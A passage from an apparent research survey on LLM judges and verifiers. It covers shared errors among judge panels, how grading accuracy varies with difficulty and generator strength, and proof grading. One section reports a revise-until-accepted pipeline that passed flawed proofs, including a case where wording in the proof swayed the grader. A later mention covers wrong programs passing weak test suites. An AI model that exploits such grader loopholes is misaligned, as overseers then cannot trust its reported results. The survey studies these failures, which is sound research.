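| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
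| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on the first task and beat it on the other three. The best judge varied between tasks, and a developer would need labelled examples to identify it.

Using judges from different model families did very little to reduce shared errors. On the first task, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the two models with the most correlated errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

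Voting also did not help in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The figure is therefore not evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively know the answers. Several of the questions that almost every model failed were ambiguous or depended on a document that the models had not received.

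### Ambiguity and human judges

Ambiguous items also reduce a panel's effective number. If 49 people choose one label and 48 another, a judge can reasonably give either answer, but Kohli's method counts one of them as an error. Of the 51 sentence pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data where people disagreed most.

Kohli also estimated the effective number for people by drawing ten annotator labels at random for each item. Ten human labels were worth only 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 independent votes on the three language tasks. Because the draws were random, these simulated annotators had no common training or background that could affect several items at once. Their errors were correlated only because some items were more contested than others. A low effective number therefore does not by itself show that judges share a fault.

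The models' errors were still much more closely related than the humans'. By the formula, the human figures imply average correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the models. On 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to 2.67 independent judges, only slightly more than on the full set. Ambiguity therefore explains some, but not most, of the overlap between models.

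The gap looks even wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, the human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, which may have had fewer surprising outcomes. When nobody expects an outcome, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation for people and models alike.

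### Less overlap among newer judges

The main evidence against widely shared errors comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The judge models read a long research report or a transcript of an AI system writing code, and decided whether it met one requirement, such as a rule about which tools to use. The errors of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong verifiers are not interchangeable.

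These percentages are not directly comparable with Kohli's correlations. Accurate judges make few errors, so even judges whose errors are moderately correlated will have a small overlap. The paper gives no formula for the overlap, but a natural reading is the number of errors both judges made divided by the number made by at least one of them. The table puts both studies on that scale, using average error rates. The error rates for the newer judges are estimated from balanced accuracy.

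| Task | Average error rate | Overlap if errors were unrelated | Actual overlap | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, nine judges | 32% | 19% | 42% | 0.39 |
| Research reports, three judges | 7% | 4% | 16% | 0.22 |
| Coding transcripts, three judges | 13% | 7% | 21% | 0.24 |

On this reading, the newer judges shared three to four times as many errors as independent judges would, but their errors were less correlated than those in Kohli's panel. Three judges with a correlation of 0.22 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges, while three of Kohli's were equivalent to 1.7 on average. If the overlap instead means the share of one judge's errors that another also made, the correlations would be about 0.09, and the three judges would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

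The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Two groups of people labelled every item, and the researchers then settled disagreements between the labels. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed. The judges in Peng's study could look for evidence in the text they were given, whereas the answers for Kohli's sentence pairs often depend on how a few words are interpreted. The studies also used different models, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

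Differences in strictness may also lower the overlap. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to reject work that met the requirement, while the other two more often accepted work that failed it. A strict judge and a lenient one err on different items, even if they share blind spots. A developer worried about false acceptance would need to know the overlap for wrongly accepted work alone, which Peng and colleagues do not report.

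### Choosing judges by their errors

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel of 32 judges on the same three language tasks as Kohli, but by Kohli's measure the panel was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 judges. The figure depends on the measure, though. They also compared the spread of the judges' labels with the spread of human labels, which meant a contested item could have more than one right answer. The panel then came as close to the human spread as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels would. Its errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 such labels.

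Choosing a panel's judges carefully helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven judges and compared them with a panel of the most accurate individuals. In every case, some other panel was both more accurate and more varied in its errors, and replacing at most two members was enough to reach it. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements between fifteenth and thirty-second. The replacements helped because the strongest judges had overlapping errors. Finding these panels requires items with trusted labels, and the accuracy gains were only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

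## How grading accuracy changes with difficulty and with the grader's own ability

Models generally grade well on the kinds of problems they solve well, but they also accept wrong answers to problems they can solve, and they sometimes give useful verdicts on problems they almost always fail. Developers rely on the general pattern if they pick the most capable verifier available, or use a verifier only on problems it could solve itself, instead of looking for verifiers with unrelated errors.

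The most detailed evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters) as both generators and verifiers. They used 2,347 mathematics problems (from school exercises to competition questions), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 problems in logic, reading and graduate science, which they grouped as natural-language reasoning. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models. For each problem, the verifiers graded eight answers from each generator, half of them correct when the generator had produced enough correct and incorrect answers.

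### Harder problems and rejected right answers

As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more of the right answers. This happened in all three subjects, across model families, and when the researchers estimated difficulty without an answer key. The share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected showed no consistent trend.

Zhou and colleagues trace many of the false rejections to mistakes in the verifiers' own solutions. In one problem, which the models solved only 7.5% of the time, two people each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. The first person moves a random ball to the second bag, and the second person then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After the first move, the second bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour, and returning either of those two works, so the answer is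 one third. The small model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, counted only the return of the ball that had moved, calculated a probability of one fifth, and rejected the answer.

To find out how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's written reasoning. On hard problems, it found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. The other 60.9% need a different explanation. Some may have been justified, because an answer counted as right if its final result was right, while the verifier was told to look for any error. A lucky guess with bad reasoning would therefore count as a false rejection if the verifier rejected it. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the right answers on hard multiple-choice questions.

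A simple calculation shows why solving the problem again leads mainly to false rejections. Suppose a verifier does nothing else. Write *s* for the chance that it solves the problem, and *m* for the chance that its answer, when wrong, matches the wrong answer it is grading. It accepts a right answer with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *s*)*m*, so:

balanced accuracy = (1 + *s* − (1 − *s*)*m*) / 2

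| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that wrong answers match | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 4.5% | 52.8% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 5% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 45% | 32.5% |

The first three rows resemble open-ended mathematics, where wrong answers rarely match. False rejections rise sharply as the problem gets harder, while false acceptances hardly change. In the last three rows, the question has only three options, so two wrong answers match half the time, and a verifier that cannot solve the question does worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning problems, some of which have three options, and give the same explanation.

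A few of those failures depend on the rules of the test. One problem states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The expected answer is "uncertain", because none of the stated facts rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favor of "no".

Difficulty may affect how well graders catch errors. Wrong answers to easy problems come mostly from weak generators, whose errors are easier to catch, so pooling results from all generators could hide the effect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a model checking proposed code fixes was more lenient on easy issues. Accounting for differences between issues cut the error of the paper's forecasts on SWE-bench, a test built from real software issues, from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

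### Errors from stronger generators

How often a verifier catches a wrong answer depends heavily on which model wrote the answer. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They used only problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once, and sampled one wrong answer per generator for each problem, so the stronger generator's errors were not on harder problems.

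In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 answers were right, checking would raise accuracy to 81% at the first of these rejection rates but only to 62% at the second.

Qwen3-32B and this verifier come from the same developer, so their similarity may play some part. But nearly all the verifiers caught fewer errors as generators improved, in all three subjects. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in older models, where checking with a fixed verifier added less as the generator became more capable.

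Weak models' errors are often easy to spot. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer of these in answers from stronger generators. In one problem, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd or both are 2, so the probability is 26/36. Llama 3.1 8B worked out the cases correctly but then counted an odd sum as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, caught the contradiction and gave the right answer itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and reached 25/36 through otherwise clear steps. When Qwen2.5-72B checked that answer, it made the same mistake and accepted 25/36.

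The verifier could solve this problem, so inability doesn't explain its verdict. It seems to have followed the solution it was given instead of checking it independently.

Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the effect. When a key is wrong, an answer marked incorrect is more likely to be correct if it came from a strong generator, and a verifier that rightly accepts it is counted as making an error. Selecting only problems on which every generator was marked wrong makes faulty keys more common in the sample. They are unlikely to account for a fall as large as that from 68% to 17%, especially since the surface errors also became rarer.

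Weak models' errors are easier to catch, so checking can bring a weak generator close to a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trailed the 27-billion-parameter version by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

### When a more capable verifier helps

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more also graded better. The pattern changes when Zhou and colleagues separate the problems by difficulty.

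On medium problems, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own pass rate (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy rose at first but levelled off near 65%. On hard problems in the other two subjects, more capable verifiers were hardly better than less capable ones.

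The explanation Zhou and colleagues suggest, that even their best verifiers were not good enough at hard problems for extra ability to help, is incomplete. On mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. If they had graded only by solving each problem again, and their wrong answers had never matched those they graded, the formula above gives about 80% for Qwen3-32B and 70% for Qwen2.5-72B. The stronger model must therefore lose its advantage when grading, perhaps by accepting plausible solutions that conflict with its own.

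On easy problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own pass rate up to about 90%, and much more steeply above that. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates close to 100%, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points. A verifier also has to notice subtle flaws in somebody else's argument, a skill its own pass rate does not measure.

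A stronger verifier is worth paying for mainly on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the generator was strong. Neither verifier helped much in those cases, so their similar performance doesn't justify relying on the cheaper one.

### Questions that the judge got wrong

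*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) splits questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly itself. Sorting them by average difficulty would not separate out the questions that the judge could not answer.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions for the study, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered every question, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict and had five of the models judge the rest, either by marking a single answer or by choosing the right one from a pair.

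The table shows each judge's agreement with the human markers when the judge had no reference answer. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

| Judge | Single answers, judge had been right | Single answers, judge had been wrong | Pairs, judge had been right | Pairs, judge had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
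| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it had got wrong. If GPT-4o had always made a choice, its figures for pairs would mean that it picked the right answer about 89% of the time on questions it had answered correctly and 65% on the others. (The researchers counted a tie when a judge changed its mind after they swapped the order.)

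Part of the drop for single answers may come from the use of kappa, which depends on the share of answers that are right. That share is probably lower on questions that the judge failed. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.50 when half the answers are right, but 0.32 when only a fifth are. A change in this share cannot explain the drop for pairs, because every pair contained one right and one wrong answer.

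When GPT-4o received an expert's answer for comparison, its agreement on pairs from questions it had failed rose from 0.30 to 0.83. It could judge most of these pairs once it knew the right answer. This is evidence that the answers were not simply harder to judge, although the questions a judge fails do tend to be harder for everyone.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, which is close to making it solve the problem first. When judges compared pairs of answers, agreement rose for all five on questions they had answered correctly. It fell for four of the five on questions they had answered incorrectly, although some of these changes were small. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the first group and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the second. Results were mixed when judges graded single answers. In another test, judges given subtly incorrect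 reference answers rejected many correct answers, as expected under the re-solving explanation.

Except for Phi-4, the judges still chose between two answers better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly. Each model answered each question only once, so these include questions it might have got right on another attempt. The results therefore do not show that a judge is useless on every question it cannot answer.

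### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Models can sometimes recognise facts they cannot recall, and Song and colleagues tested whether this helps models check their own answers. Their central measure was the generation-verification gap. For each question, they drew 128 answers from a model and had the same model score them.

Every Qwen2 model gained less than 1 percentage point of accuracy from filtering its own answers to trivia questions, although the largest, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of the questions correctly. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, that model solved only 8.8%, but filtering its own attempts added 17.0 points. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing on these puzzles.

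Sudoku shows that a model with a low pass rate can still check answers usefully, but that checking can require an ability small models lack, even when the rules are simple. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many examples of checked mathematics during training but few of checked Sudoku.

Davidson and colleagues found more favourable results for facts. Their small models learned to recognise invented facts before they could produce them. The researchers also tested models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither state the fact nor recognise it. With more coverage, they could recognise it but often not state it, and with enough coverage they could do both.

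For professional basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, filtering 100 of them would leave 40 right and 6 wrong, raising accuracy from 50% to 87%. That is a far larger gain than the older models achieved on trivia.

But the researchers again supplied the wrong answers, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to reject. In a test on the weekly American song chart, they asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten, which suggests that plausible errors are harder to reject.

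More reasoning did not close the gap between recalling and recognising facts, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. The smallest model, GPT 5.4 Nano, declined to answer most questions about less-covered events, but it did not similarly decline when asked to verify a statement. Developers therefore cannot rely on a verifier to decline when it lacks the knowledge to judge.

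### Evidence from newer models

The studies by Zhou et al. and Krumdick et al. used models from 2024 to mid-2025. Zhou et al. also tested Qwen3-235B, a larger 2025 model, on mathematics. Like the other models, it accepted more correct answers on easier problems and caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

The results for two Qwen3 models that reason at length may be more relevant to current systems. These verifiers also struggled to catch strong generators' errors. As problems got harder, they were more likely to reject correct answers and, unlike the other models, also more likely to accept wrong ones.

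Tests on 2026 models are narrower. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired solvable engineering problems with flawed versions that a model should reject. Models that solved more problems generally rejected more flawed ones (rank correlation 0.70), but two models with similar solving ability can differ greatly in how readily they object. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed versions, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. The models were deciding whether to answer a problem, not grading somebody's answer, and a model may notice a flaw but answer anyway.

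*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong programs that had passed a weak set of tests. Two models from leading developers had trouble recognising such errors in their own programs, as did the best of the other readers tested. The paper treats this as a reason for further research, not as an established result. Mathematical proofs need separate treatment because there may be no final answer to compare. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) examines whether smaller models can check proofs that only larger ones can write.

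### Several boundaries

False rejections increase gradually as problems get harder, with no sign of a sudden jump when problems become too hard for the verifier to solve. False acceptances depend more on the generator, so a strong generator can get errors past a verifier even on problems the verifier could solve. The Sudoku results look more like a threshold, but the Qwen2 models tested jump from 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the change could be gradual between those sizes.

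Even when a verifier's accuracy falls gradually, the answers it accepts can become unreliable quickly, because the generator is also right less often. For example, a verifier might accept 65% of right answers and reject 65% of wrong ones, which matches the plateau on hard mathematics. If the generator is right half the time, 65% of the accepted answers are right, but if it is right a fifth of the time, only 32% are.

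## Graders of mathematical proofs they may not be able to produce

Competition proofs give the clearest evidence about how models grade work at the limit of their ability, because expert mathematicians can determine whether a proof is correct. The problem often states the conclusion, so a grader has to follow the argument.

### Revising a proof until the grader accepts it

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can occur when copies of one model write and grade a proof. The grader lists flaws and the generator repeatedly revises the proof until the grader accepts it. Revision removes the flaws the grader notices, but a fatal flaw it overlooks can remain. The researchers call this a cognitive well because the process settles on a wrong proof that further checking does not correct.

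The main example is a pipeline that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built in 2025. Luong, Hwang and colleagues ran it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 hard problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). A run succeeded when a proof passed five checks in a row, and failed after ten rejections in a row or 30 rounds of revision. Each problem got up to 100 runs.

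The pipeline accepted a proof for 28 of the 30 problems. Dang and colleagues report that each accepted proof received full marks in five separate calls to the grader, but that most were completely wrong. Human experts gave the pipeline 24.8% of the available points. At 7 points per problem, that is 52 points out of 210, enough for at most seven perfect proofs, so at least 21 of the 28 accepted proofs had a flaw.

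When Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline themselves, the result was much better. It accepted proofs for only 15 problems, and an automatic grader with a reference solution gave full marks to 14 of them and zero to the other. Part of the difference is due to the 100 runs in the earlier test, which gave flawed proofs many more chances to pass. But even if all 13 additional proofs accepted in that test were flawed, the total would be 14, still short of the 21 flawed proofs it had. The automatic grader probably missed some errors that human experts would have caught.

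The wrong proof in the second test included an admission that the generator had not found a complete solution, and a claim that it had rigorously proved two partial results. Dang and colleagues ran the grader on this text 20 more times, and it accepted the text 6 times. When they deleted the admission, the grader rejected the text all 20 times. They conclude that the admission led the grader to check whether the partial results were true and to ignore whether those results solved the problem.

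Using the same model to write and grade proofs is therefore not the only cause of these failures, since a better prompt might have closed this loophole without changing the model. Dang and colleagues attribute the 28-problem result to a loophole of this kind, although they studied it closely in only one proof. The loophole is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a grader with a different and much stricter prompt also failed. That grader, part of their own pipeline, gave 6 points out of 7 to a completely wrong solution when they disabled the step that tests doubtful claims separately from the proof.

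### Graders with a reference solution

Grading final answers is nearly a solved problem when a reference answer is available. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare final answers with known ones, and its verdicts matched human verdicts on 791 of 800 solutions. For proofs, they built ProofAutoGrader, the grader that Dang's group used, by giving the same model a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its average scores for 14 public models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on hard ones.

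Averages over 30 problems can hide many mistakes on individual proofs. In one proof, a model showed that a quantity A was at least as large as both B and C, then wrongly concluded that B was at least as large as C. (5 is larger than both 2 and 3, but 2 is not larger than 3.) ProofAutoGrader missed the error even though it had a correct solution for comparison. It also rejected an unusual proof that a human had given 6 points, because one step left out a condition that was easy to supply.

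Dang and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader with their own strict grader on 1,000 proofs that experts had marked. Both graders use Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the table, a grader accepts a proof if it gives the proof at least 6 points, and a proof counts as good if the experts gave it at least 6.

| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, no reference | 17.2% | 26.1% | 78% |
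| Strict prompt with three attempts at the problem | 26.9% | 8.8% | 82% |
| ProofAutoGrader, with reference and guidelines | 31.7% | 6.2% | 81% |

The grader with a trusted solution accepted nearly twice as many flawed proofs as the strict grader without one. The two graders also had different prompts, so this does not mean that a reference solution makes a grader worse. A reference solution does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate, though, and a demanding prompt can lower that rate but cause more false rejections. Dang's group prefers the strict grader inside a pipeline, where rejecting a good proof only means another round of work.

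*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a reference by keeping the grading model fixed and changing what it received. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs of 145 competition problems by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. The table shows how many points too high each grader's scores were on average.

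| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Without help, every grader was too generous. A marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn or lose points, helped much more than a reference solution. DeepSeek-R1 hardly benefited from seeing a correct proof. The marking schemes helped partly because the experts had used the same ones. When the researchers gave o3 newly written schemes instead of the experts', along with the reference, its average error rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20, still below the 1.33 it had with the reference alone.

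Without the reference and marking scheme, o3 inflated scores most for the worst proofs, giving an average of 1.7 points too many to those that the experts had scored from 0 to 2. It gave full marks to one proof from the Putnam, an American university competition. With the reference and marking scheme, it found that a central inequality in that proof failed in some cases and gave the proof 1 point.

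Ma and colleagues also found that o3 over-scored by 1.4 points on problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or less. They conclude that difficulty solving a problem directly impairs grading, but the evidence does not establish this, because other models also tend to write their worst proofs on the problems o3 cannot solve. A grader that over-scores bad proofs would produce the same pattern whether or not it could solve the problem.

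### o3 as a grader of its own proofs

ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues built, takes the median of five scores from o3 with both kinds of help. Its score was within one point of the expert score on 77.7% of proofs, while two experts were within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that both marked.

ProofGrader made the most errors on o3's own proofs. Its score was off by more than one point on 28.9% of them, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two generators. The paper labels both of the lower figures as Gemini's, so it is unclear which is DeepSeek-R1's. The higher error rate could reflect the own-error effect, but only if o3 scored its own proofs too high. The next table gives the average over-scoring for each generator, using single grading runs with both kinds of help.

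| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | 1.42 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On average, o3 scored its own proofs too low, while Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 scored theirs too high. But all three graders scored Gemini's proofs too high, so something about the proofs themselves explains part of the error. Comparing two graders on the same proofs helps separate this effect from a grader's bias toward its own proofs. Gemini's scores were 0.52 points higher than o3's on DeepSeek-R1's proofs and 1.11 points higher on Gemini's own, so Gemini gave its own proofs about 0.6 extra points. With DeepSeek-R1 as the comparison grader, the figure is about 0.8. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1 gave its own proofs 0.2 to 0.4 extra points, and o3 gave its own 0.05 to 0.24. The paper gives no margins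 of error for these averages, and the o3 figure is too small to mean much.

A likelier reason for o3's errors on its own proofs is that they were the best of the three sets. A nearly complete proof takes finer judgment to score than a worthless one, which is easy to score once the grader has a reference solution and marking scheme. Ma and colleagues also tested o3 on proofs by two small models, about 70% of which were worth no points. Its average error was 0.49 points when it had both the reference solution and the marking scheme. With neither, its average error was 1.76 points, slightly worse than on the stronger models' proofs. Zhou and colleagues had found that, in problems with a final answer, weak generators' errors were easier to catch than strong generators' errors. In these proofs, that was true only when the grader had help.

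### Planted errors in olympiad solutions

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) controlled the errors by planting them. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and introduced flaws, each of which should lower the score by a certain number of points. They tested 20 models on the resulting 48 solutions.

No model agreed with the human scores as closely as two human markers agreed with each other. The two markers' agreement was 0.76 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. They gave the same score to only 58% of the solutions but were within one point of each other on 85%.

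In one of the two settings tested, the models received the reference solution and marking scheme. Each flawed solution was an altered version of a correct one, so comparing the two should have been easier than judging an unfamiliar argument. However, planted errors may differ from those that models make themselves, and six problems are a small sample.

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method in which the model defends every possible score from 0 to 7 and then rates how fair each defence is. The method uses most of its remaining checks on the scores that look most plausible. Its agreement with the human scores was 26.4% higher than ProofGrader's, and its grading error was 14% smaller. The model received no new information about the problem, so at least some of the graders' errors came from how they reached a score.

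### Checking each step

The results in *Hard2Verify* are more favourable to graders. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions better than a grader that accepts every step would have. Separate results for each grader show how many wrong steps that grader still accepted.

The benchmark contains 1,860 steps from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human annotators marked 58% of the steps correct. The agreement figures below follow from each grader's published acceptance rates. In the last column, a solution is accepted only if the grader accepts every step.

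| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Agreement on steps | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 58.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 87.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 21.4% | 84.1% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 74.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 63.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
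| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.4% | 86.8% | 54.6% | 69.6% |

Among the weakest graders, Llama 3.3 did only slightly better than accepting everything, and Qwen2.5 did worse. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better, catching almost four in five wrong steps while accepting most of the correct ones. These figures cover solutions from all three generators, so they do not measure self-grading alone. GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's solutions, even though GPT-5 also graded its own, which suggests that Gemini's errors were hard for both graders to spot.

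GPT-5 did even better on whole solutions, rejecting 148 of the 158 flawed ones (94%). To reject a solution, it had to flag only one wrong step, and the flawed solutions contained about five on average because a step that relies on an earlier error also counts as wrong. But the first step GPT-5 flagged was the actual first error in only 68% of the flawed solutions. A generator that revises its proof based on such feedback may start at the wrong step.

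This is good evidence that a model can usefully grade proofs near the limit of its ability. The three generators, including GPT-5, produced only 42 entirely correct solutions out of 200. But the evidence does not show that every model can do the same. A smaller open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step in which Gemini claimed a general result but proved it for only one input.

### Small models with several prompts

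Better proof writers are not always much better graders. On the hard problems that Luong and colleagues used, o3 earned 20.5% of the points and Google's medal-winning Deep Think system earned 65.7%. The researchers also had both systems sort 1,000 proofs into four levels of quality without a reference. o3 chose the right level 54.0% of the time and Deep Think 50.2%, although Deep Think's average error in points was slightly smaller. The proofs came from Google's internal models, so any tendency to overlook a related model's errors could have lowered Deep Think's accuracy.

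*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* goes further and argues that small models can check proofs as well as the best ones. The researchers compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. The models judged whether proofs were correct without a reference solution or marking scheme. The proofs came from three collections, including ProofBench and the 1,000 proofs just mentioned.

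Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was leniency. Their false acceptance rates were on average 13.3 percentage points higher than those of the larger models, while their false rejection rates were only 1.1 points higher. Sometimes they repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument themselves and accepted the proof as if it were complete.

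The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step check lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because the model rejected many correct proofs. Checking step by step therefore does not ensure good results, although GPT-5 succeeded with it on *Hard2Verify*.

The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for prompts that would help the larger GPT-OSS model find the errors in 140 flawed proofs, and it produced 12. At least one prompt led the model to the actual error in all but three of the proofs (the paper's introduction gives the number missed as five). One prompt tells the model to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs, so that the model's habit of filling gaps helps it find them.

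This suggests that the small model often had the mathematical knowledge to find the error. But a user would not know which of the 12 prompts gave the right verdict, and with some of them the model rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. GPT-OSS also judged for itself whether it had found the right error, by comparing its response with a description of the error that GPT-5 Mini had written using a reference solution.

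For practical use, a second search combined one general prompt, run five times, with seven specialised prompts. The grader accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. This method raised the balanced accuracy of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3.5 also roughly matched those two models on another of the three collections. The researchers had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS, so the gains were not specific to that model.

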